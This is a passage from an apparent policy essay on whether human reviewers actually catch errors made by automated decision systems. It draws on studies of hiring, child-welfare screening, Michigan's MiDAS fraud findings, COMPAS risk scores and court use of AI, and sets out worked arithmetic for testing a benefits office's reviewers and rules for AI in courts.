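An official who has half an hour, the payslips and the authority to change an award may still approve a wrong one or change a right one. The benefits office has to measure how often each happens. Suppose that, among the 10,000 flagged claims, its officials correct 1,200 of the 2,000 errors (60%) and wrongly overturn 240 of the 8,000 correct decisions (3%). The software made 4,000 errors across all claims, so the decisions after review contain 4,000 − 1,200 + 240 = 3,040 errors. Officials missed 800 of these and created 240, and the other 2,000 are in unflagged claims. The calculation leaves out the few errors that officials find in the random sample.

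If officials reviewed all 100,000 claims with the same success, they would correct 2,400 errors and create 2,880, leaving 4,480 errors. A law requiring a person to check every claim could therefore lead to more wrong decisions than using the software alone. On the flagged claims, where one in five is wrong, review would reduce errors unless officials overturned at least 15% of the correct decisions.

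The best evidence on what real reviewers achieve comes mostly from other kinds of work.

### Hiring and lending advice in Italy and Germany

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on human oversight, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It began with 528 people from Italy and Germany who played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to pay back.

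The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 received advice from the fair AI and 477 from the discriminatory one. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

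The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also shifted choices against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were far apart, participants chose the applicant it recommended only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

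EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this and also show that a reviewer who often disagrees with the software can still pass on its bias, because a slight but consistent influence adds up over thousands of decisions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about factual mistakes, because the professionals had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory models, which predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, against 85% for the fair ones. An official gains nothing by missing a late payslip. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A benefits office that wants its officials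 to resist discriminatory advice should therefore tell them so in writing.

### Civil servants, and doctors with a language model

Studies of automation bias among pilots in automated cockpits, many from the 1990s, distinguished between two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm, and an error of commission by acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it. These studies are no longer a useful guide to benefits work, since a pilot has seconds to decide and an official has minutes or days, but a test of human review should still include both kinds of error.

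*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments on automation bias in government decisions. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the experiments.

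The second experiment did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade as officials forget the scandal or retire.

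Language models add a difficulty because they can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The study involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no errors.

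This trial was small and used invented patients and a model that is now old. But its design is close to the one a benefits office needs, and it suggests that training alone does not protect people from persuasive mistakes.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt where the AI was better. An office therefore cannot assume that adding a person to accurate software will make decisions more accurate.

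### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

Some reviewers notice when software is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has used official records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the risk of removal is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

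Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the live system had been reading some records as zero, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Workers sent 66% of the cases with a mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of those where the label was wrong, even though they needed the same approval to disagree with a wrong label. They did better still when the tool understated the risk. Among cases that showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their choices matched the scores more closely after the launch than before, so they had not simply ignored the tool.

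De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers still had the phone call and the original records, which contained the correct entries, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff might do worse, but the study could not test this.

The result is encouraging, but workers still investigated more than half of the families with a wrong mandatory label, and except at the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing when the tool overstated the risk. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the recalculated score the tool should have shown, which can itself be inaccurate for a given family. The share of investigations in which the county opened a new case for the family rose from 18% before the launch to 21% after it, which is some evidence that the workers chose well.

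Benefits offices should note that their officials, if they behave like the call workers, will be better at spotting risks the software missed than at clearing tenants it wrongly flagged.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan has records of how fraud accusations made by software turned out with and without an official's involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The agency later rechecked the fraud penalties that people had not appealed.

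Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share the agency later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,100 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. University of Michigan (2024) repeated the figure in an account of the victims' $20 million settlement.

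These figures do not establish that investigators halved the error rate. The computer referred some cases to investigators and kept others, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The count also leaves out everyone whom an investigator cleared, because those people never received a penalty. About 9,900 wrong findings got past the investigators. The reversal rate would be 44% whether they had also cleared another 9,900 wrongly flagged people, catching half of the errors that reached them, or had cleared nobody and caught none.

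A person may still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency, in most reversals the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017), much as Robodebt averaged annual income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed spreading wages this way.

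An investigator who applied the averaging rule carefully would still have reached the wrong result. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator with more time might have done at the outset. Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. This was an improvement, but staff would have repeated most of the same mistakes if the agency had kept the averaging rule.

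### Why an override rate proves little

Clerks in Poland's job centres seldom changed which of the three profiles the software gave an unemployed person. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases in early statistics, and in less than 4% over the longer run. The clerks may well have been rubber-stamping the results. They probably didn't agree with nearly all of them, since 44% of job centres said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work.

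But the number alone does not establish this. Clerks entered many of the answers the software used to assign a profile, and some chose answers to get the profile they wanted. The statistics would count such a case as agreement with the software. The clerks also had no clear standard for a correct result. The ministry had set the scoring so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle profile, and later raised the target to 70%. A clerk therefore could not call a profile wrong in the way that an award of £90 is wrong when the law requires £150.

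A high override rate can be just as misleading. The table compares three ways officials at the benefits office might handle the 10,000 flagged claims, assuming that whenever they change a wrong decision, the new one is right.

| What officials do | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate | Errors left of the original 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4,000 |
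| Check the evidence | 1,200 | 240 | 14.4% | 3,040 |
| Change about one claim in seven at random | 288 | 1,152 | 14.4% | 4,864 |

A manager needs the correct answer for each claim to tell careful officials from those who override at random. The override rate alone does not distinguish the two groups, even though the random group leaves 1,824 more wrong decisions.

### Green's case against oversight rules

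In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, used evidence of this kind to criticize 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, insist that officials keep their discretion, or require their involvement to be meaningful. The policies all assume that people can oversee algorithms well. Green argued that the research shows people mostly cannot, because they struggle to judge how accurate predictions are and often override them in biased ways.

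If that is right, an oversight rule that fails can also make a poor system seem acceptable, because a minister can tell parliament that a person always has the final say. The rule may also turn the official into one of Elish's moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. Green therefore wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review and reject the plan.

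One reply is that Green was too pessimistic about people. The Allegheny call workers resisted some faulty scores, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides newer evidence from Denmark. It studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at an AI system's list of candidates before searching for others themselves. The study compared women's chances of hearing from a recruiter with men's, with a ratio of 1 meaning equal chances. The ratio would have been 0.699 if recruiters had contacted the AI's top candidates automatically. It was 0.813 when they ignored the list and 0.854 when they used it and then searched.

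Recruiters were not randomly assigned to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the rest. The system also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which few benefits offices could do. The ratio measures equal treatment of men and women, not whether recruiters found the best candidates.

The candidates recruiters picked from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791, while those they found by searching afterwards had a ratio of 0.876. Much of the improvement therefore came from recruiters looking beyond the list. An official who can only approve or reject a proposed award cannot look for alternatives in this way.

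Another reply is that imperfect review can be worth having. At the benefits office, officials reduce the number of errors by 960. At £300 per error, that prevents £288,000 in losses, mostly to tenants, while 10,000 reviews at £9 each cost about £90,000. Abolishing the reviews because officials miss 40% of errors would make tenants worse off. But this does not really answer Green, because the calculation depends on knowing the 60% and 3% figures, and he was asking agencies to find out such figures.

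A stronger objection is that his test could favour the status quo. An agency would have to prove that software with oversight works, without ever having had to prove the same of officials working alone. If those officials wrongly decide 8% of claims, rejecting software that gets 4% wrong would leave twice as many claims wrongly decided. The remedy is to apply the same test to the existing process.

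Proof can also be hard to get before launch. Officials may behave differently in a trial than they would with real tenants and deadlines, and a small council cannot run a large trial. These are reasons for councils to share trials and for an office to start with a limited launch and keep measuring, but they don't justify launching with no evidence. Green's burden of proof seems right for decisions that can take away someone's income, provided the proof also covers the people the software would replace.

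### How to run the test

The office needs a set of claims for which it knows the correct award. It can have two experienced officials separately work out the awards in closed claims from the original evidence, then settle any disagreement. Someone outside the team, preferably a lawyer, should check the rules the officials apply, because a test based on a wrong rule would miss the errors that rule causes. Michigan's investigators, for example, would have passed any test in which the agency marked averaged wages as correct.

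Suppose the office assembles 1,000 such claims, of which 200 have a wrong proposed award and 800 a correct one, the same error rate as in the real flagged claims. If half of the proposed awards were wrong, officials would soon expect errors and check more carefully than they do in ordinary work. They should also have the usual 20 minutes for each claim and the usual screen. Before launch, they can work through the claims in a trial run. After launch, the office can add about four a day to the ordinary queue without telling officials which ones they are.

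For each claim, the office records whether the final award is correct. An official who raises the software's £90 award to £120 when the tenant should receive £150 has overridden the software without correcting the error. The office reports corrections and wrongful overrides separately.

If officials correct 120 of the 200 errors, the correction rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 53% to 67%. If they overturn 24 of the 800 correct awards, the wrongful override rate is 3%, with a range of about 2% to 4.4%. Over a year, about 2,820 errors would remain at the best ends of both ranges and about 3,290 at the worst. The uncertainty is greater than these ranges suggest when only four officials take part, because one careless official can change the result. The office should look at each official's figures, mainly to see who needs help.

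An average can also conceal a type of error that officials hardly ever catch:

| Error planted in the test | Number | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage data a month late | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Wrong details of who lives in the home | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Missing second job | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All errors | 200 | 120 | 60% |

Based on these invented results, the office should keep sending late wage data to officials, but it should repair the data feed instead of relying on officials to find second jobs. Managers who saw only a single figure of 60% might have hired more reviewers instead.

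For comparison, officials should also decide another 1,000 claims of the same kind without seeing the software's proposed award, with claims assigned to the two sets at random. The office already knows that the software alone gets 200 of every 1,000 flagged claims wrong. Officials who see its answer miss 80 of those errors and create 24 new ones, which leaves 104 wrong. If officials who don't see it get 130 wrong, officials and software together do best. If they get 90 wrong, the software's answer is making officials' decisions worse, and the office should hide it from them or stop producing it for these claims. The extra set takes about 330 hours, or roughly a quarter of a post.

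Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the least demanding, handover, people can take over when the system fails. At the second, they detect and correct its errors. At the most demanding, synergy, people and software together do better than either alone. The comparisons test for the second and third levels. If officials using the software make 104 errors, against 200 for the software alone and 130 for officials alone, the office has achieved synergy. If officials alone make only 90, they are still correcting the software's errors, but tenants would be better off if officials decided the flagged claims themselves. Neither result shows whether staff could take over if the software failed entirely, so the office should also hold a practice day with the software switched off.

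To test for selective adherence, the office can create pairs of claims that are identical except for the tenant's name or nationality, and give each version to a different official. If officials correct 70% of wrongly low awards for tenants with Dutch-sounding names but only 50% for tenants with Turkish-sounding ones, the review is discriminatory, even if the software treats both groups alike.

Planted errors can only cover mistakes that somebody has thought of. A senior official should therefore also redecide a random sample of real claims that colleagues have already reviewed, including those where they agreed with the software. This will reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated, such as those caused by an employer that has started reporting holiday pay twice.

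The office should repeat the test at least once a year and whenever it changes the software, the screen or the time allowed for each claim, even if the new software is more accurate. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters gained more from lower-quality AI, apparently because good AI made them pay less attention. Suppose an update cuts the errors among the 10,000 flagged claims from 2,000 to 1,000, but officials then correct only 20% of them, while still overturning 3% of the correct awards. They would correct 200 errors and create 270, so the review, which used to remove a net 960 errors, would now add 70. The office could not detect this from the software's improved accuracy or from the override rate of 4.7%.

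## Human judgment in court decisions that use AI

The benefits office can set its officials' workloads, plant claims with known errors in their queues and retrain anyone who misses too many of the errors. A government cannot manage judges that way. If a minister could discipline judges for departing too often from the software's answer, nobody could trust those judges to rule against the government, which is a party in benefits appeals.

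Judges must also reach the right result through a fair process. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing before an independent tribunal when it decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. A tribunal hearing a tenant's appeal, for example, must listen to both her and the office, and give reasons that address their arguments. Higher courts can correct those reasons, but later judges may follow them, so a mistake in one judgment can affect people in other cases.

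### Who can manage the risks in a court

Courts need a risk management system too, because software can misread a tribunal's file as easily as an agency's. But the people running it should examine the software and leave the judges' decisions to the appeal courts. For example, staff can test whether a summarising program leaves out evidence without asking whether a particular judge allows too many appeals. Senior judges or a judicial council, with their own technical staff, should decide how much error is acceptable and have the power to switch a program off. If the ministry that defends benefits appeals also supplies the tribunal's software, the tribunal should not rely on the ministry's tests.

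In Brazil, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises court administration and has members from the judiciary, the public prosecution service, the bar and civil society. Under the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), each court rates the risk of its own AI systems. A national committee can change the rating, order an impact assessment and set the minimum frequency of audits. Courts must report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours, and must shut down a system if they cannot remove its discriminatory bias. The committee has no disciplinary powers, but it monitors breaches and can refer them to a body that has those powers.

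The resolution recommends using ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's standards, as far as possible, as references for running AI models securely. It does not mention ISO 31000.

One weakness is that a court has a reason to give its own software a low risk rating. Another is that the 2025 text let only the committee members from the Council and the judiciary vote. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society could only speak, although they may be the first to notice that a program has misread a file. CNJ (2026) changed the committee's membership rules in March 2026. The committee may also have lacked a full list of the AI projects it was supervising, since minutes from CNJ (2025) show that in November 2025 the courts had ten days to report theirs.

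The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, has data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise court software, and their work "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities". A regulator could therefore make a supplier repair a drafting program but could not reopen the judgments judges had written with it. Only an appeal court could do that, so the regulator should at least tell the courts which judgments the fault may have affected.

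### Which court software counts as high-risk

The AI Act's high-risk category includes software intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Recital 61, which explains this category in the Act's preamble, excludes purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, and states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". However, a recital only helps courts interpret the Act's articles, and none of those articles expressly forbids states from letting software decide cases. Someone challenging an automated judgment would probably have to rely mainly on the right to a fair trial.

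The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts. The table compares some of them with the risk categories in Brazil's resolution.

| What the software does | European Commission's examples | Brazil's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment | High-risk | Low risk if the judge instructs it, supervises it and settles the final text |
| Concludes how the law applies to the facts | High-risk | High risk |
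| Summarises documents | May be high-risk if it selects the key arguments for the judge | Low risk under human supervision |
| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit the claim | Low risk under human supervision |
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk | Low risk if a person checks the result |

These examples are not law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

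The Brazilian and European rules differ most on drafting. A program can hardly draft a judgment without concluding how the law applies to the facts, so a Brazilian court could plausibly classify it as either high-risk or low-risk. A high-risk classification requires the court to publish the conclusions of an impact assessment and arrange regular audits, while a low-risk one requires only periodic monitoring and review. The European Commission treats even programs that draft orders for small claims or undisputed debts as high-risk, because the draft is so close to the final decision. The European classification is better, since a judge with many cases may change little in a draft that reads well.

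Brazilian courts may not cite a software prediction of reoffending, based on a person's traits or behaviour, as grounds for a decision. Many American courts, by contrast, consult such predictions when they set bail or pass sentence.

The Commission excludes transcription even though it accepts that errors in a transcript may affect people's rights. If a program writes "I did know" where a witness said "I didn't know", the judge may wrongly disbelieve her. Courts should check disputed passages against the recording whether or not the Act requires it.

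The Commission's most useful exemption is for a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions the draft has missed, as long as it does not suggest the answers. By then the judge has worked through the case, so the program has much less chance to influence her decision.

Two international bodies issued non-binding guidance for courts in December 2025. The guidelines from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set out 15 principles, including human oversight. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* reports that 44% of the judicial workers UNESCO surveyed already used AI tools, but only 9% had received training. The more practical *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of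 Justice (CEPEJ), calls for a risk assessment before any launch and for pilot projects that the court can reverse. It also recommends keeping AI out of cases that require a new interpretation of the law.

CEPEJ also wants courts to be open about using AI to draft decisions. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention it in the judgment, although the court's internal system must log it. CEPEJ's position seems right, because a party who does not know that AI drafted the reasons has less cause to check them for invented cases. A judge might fear, however, that every mention will provoke an appeal.

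### The written warnings in *State v. Loomis*

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis could not examine how COMPAS had produced the scores, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret.

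The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains a score. The warning must tell the judge that:

- the company's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how the tool weighs each factor
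- the score describes groups and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk
- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population
- some studies suggest that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- its developers designed it for decisions that prison authorities make after sentencing.

This information was worth knowing, but a judge can do very little with it. The warning about minority offenders gives no figures, and even exact figures would be hard to apply. Suppose police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of those rearrested as "high risk", and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, and 200 in the second, 80 of them wrongly. This means it wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who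 are not rearrested, against 10% in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both. While the groups' rearrest rates differ, neither an adjustment to the tool nor a judge reading one report can equalise all of these rates at once, unless the tool's predictions are perfect.

The requirement for independent reasons is also hard to enforce. A judge can give the same reasons for a five-year sentence and a six-year one, and an appeal court cannot tell whether the score led to the extra year. Written reasons do not reliably show what influenced a decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites research on trademark cases in which US federal courts claimed to apply up to 13 factors but appeared to rely on only two.

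Loomis had no way to answer the secret formula behind his score. Nobody can inspect a judge's intuition either, as a defender of *Loomis* could point out, but a defendant can respond to the reasons a judge gives. A court would do better to exclude a score unless the defence can see the factors, their weights and the tool's error rates in local cases.

### What judges do with risk scores

The tools are moderately accurate. A review of six pretrial tools, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values for the area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. A value of 0.70 means that the tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

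In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 members of the public to read short descriptions of defendants and predict whether they would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone. In a later experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen (2021) asked for decisions as well as predictions. Seeing the score made participants more sensitive to risk when they chose whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A score that improves people's predictions can therefore also change how much weight they give to risk compared with a defendant's liberty. The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed.

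Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the default more often, which widened the racial gap across the state.

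Virginia's legislature wanted a sentencing score to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no detectable fall in imprisonment or gain in public safety. Judges often departed from the score, especially to be lenient to young defendants. Young people tend to score as high-risk because they reoffend more, but many judges think that youth makes a person less to blame. These judges may have understood the score and still thought that risk was only one consideration in sentencing. This does not explain why Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the score recommended, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect the judges' own bias.

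All these studies of real courts compare cases that may have differed in other ways, a problem that a randomised trial mostly avoids. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether the judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. An early report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did next. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate.

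The trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time. They might have made most of the same decisions without it, so that figure does not measure the score's influence. The trial could also have missed a small effect. If half the cases came with a score and about 30% of defendants reoffended or missed court, a difference of up to four percentage points in that rate between the two halves could easily be due to chance. Imai's group has since run a second trial in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to look for ways to improve the tool.

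Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions with a machine-learned model and estimated that it could reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But their simulation assumed that judges would follow the model's recommendations. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that about 90% did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances.

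A government that let only good judges override the score would be choosing who decides cases. A court can instead show each judge her own results privately and publish figures for the whole court, including overrides by race. Before buying a scoring tool, it should also run a trial like Dane County's, which tests the tool without grading any judge.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing evidence does not show judges relying too heavily on risk scores. That is reassuring about bail and sentencing, but it may not apply to language models, because they can give a judge a finished judgment that she only has to sign, while a judge who rejects a score still has to work out her own decision.

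### Judgments and summaries written by language models

Some courts already use generative AI for routine work. In a CEPEJ survey in October 2025, 46% of the 33 respondents said that courts in their country used it, mostly to summarise documents and help with editing. None reported that courts used it to estimate the outcome of a case numerically.

Several judges have since had to correct or defend decisions that contained invented material. In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research,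 and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

False citations can also reach a judgment through the parties. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, the husband's lawyer prepared an order that relied on two cases that did not exist, and the trial judge signed it. The Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that she had used AI.

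In India, a junior civil judge in Andhra Pradesh cited four non-existent judgments in a property dispute. The state's High Court let the order stand because it considered the legal principle sound, but in early 2026 the Supreme Court described such reliance on invented judgments as misconduct rather than a mere error. The High Court's approach saves the parties a second hearing, but they were entitled to the judge's actual reasons, and she supported the reasons she gave with fictional authorities.

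Citations are the easiest part to check. A program can confirm that a case exists, but a person must read the cited passage to see whether it supports the point. Neals's opinion would have passed a check that only confirmed the case names were real.

Facts are harder to check because a summary does not show what it has left out. Suppose a tribunal hears 500 benefits appeals a year and uses a model to summarise the files. Staff list the important facts in 100 closed files by hand and find that the model's summaries omitted at least one such fact in four of the files. At that rate, about 20 summaries a year would omit an important fact, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 50. If the omitted fact is a tenant's stay in hospital, the judge may never ask about it. The judge should therefore check the original documents for every fact that could change the result, and ask both parties whether the summary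 is complete.

Judge Christopher McNall used AI more carefully in *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax case. He used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a dispute over disclosure, and said so in his decision. He had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and he did not use AI for legal research. He thought the case suitable because he was deciding it on paper and did not have to assess any witness's honesty. Checking summaries this carefully reduces the time they save, so tribunals should measure whether using AI in this way still saves time.

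The reasons and the outcome must come from the judge. Experiments have found that judges can be influenced by the first figure they see. If an AI draft awards a tenant £2,000, a judge who might have awarded £3,000 may settle on £2,200. Judges should therefore decide the outcome and note their main reasons before asking for a draft. Brazil's resolution comes close to this by requiring drafting to follow the judge's instructions. Tribuna de Minas quotes Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the Council member responsible for the resolution, as promising that nobody will be judged by a robot. A court can support that promise by keeping the judge's dated notes with the draft and allowing only an appeal court to ask for them.

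### Small disputes without a judge

Some people would let software decide small, rule-bound disputes and give the loser a right to go to a judge. Suppose a shop refuses to refund £60 for a kettle that never arrived. If a hearing costs the buyer a day's pay and takes a year to arrange, she will probably give up, so her right to a human judge is worth very little. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, went further in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), arguing that if software can write opinions as persuasive as a good judge's, people should accept it as a judge.

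Germany already automates part of this work with simple rules. A creditor can apply for a payment order on a standard form, and a court may process it by machine without examining whether the debt exists. The debtor then has two weeks to object, and if she does, the dispute can go to a judge. In 2022, Estonia's justice ministry denied frequent press reports that the country was building a robot judge for small claims.

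The case for keeping judges is partly about legitimacy. The buyer may accept losing to someone who listened to her, and a judge can notice that a rule has become unfair and say so in public. CEPEJ supports keeping judges, and wants people always to have effective access to a human judge and the output of generative AI never to be binding. A language model whose orders took effect automatically would violate the second principle even if every losing party could appeal. A fixed-rule system like Germany's would not, because it is not generative AI. In the EU, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions means any such scheme would normally also need a statute with safeguards.

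A right to appeal also protects fewer people than its supporters expect because few of those wronged are likely to use it, as with reviews at the benefits office. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that, where data existed, American courts had resolved more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits by default judgment for the plaintiff. Many of those defendants may have owed the money, but the courts did not test whether they did.

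Software can reasonably issue an order for a fixed sum that nobody disputes, because there is nothing for a judge to resolve. But if a buyer and a shop disagree about whether a kettle arrived, a judge should decide whom to believe, even if the sum is only £60. The hearing can be short and online. Disputes in which someone could lose their home or income should go to a judge from the start.

For undisputed claims, the debtor should be able to object for free and without giving reasons, and her objection should suspend the order and lead to a fresh hearing. An appeal is much harder for her, since she may have to pay a fee and show that the first decision was wrong. Court staff should also check a random sample of unopposed orders against the contract and the proof of delivery, because a debtor who never received the letter cannot object.

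## Checking that agencies comply and stopping a failing system

A benefits office has an incentive not to look for wrong decisions, because it has to pay to correct the ones it finds. If it never looks, it can truthfully say it knows of none. A statute that only requires the office to manage its risks doesn't remove this incentive, so people outside the office must have some of the information about errors and some of the power to act on it.

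### What can bind a public body

Publication is the cheapest way to check that agencies comply. If an agency must publish its risk assessment and error rate and list its software in a public register, charities and journalists can see what is missing. *Risk Assessments*, by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that an assessment can become a box-checking exercise if it isn't published.

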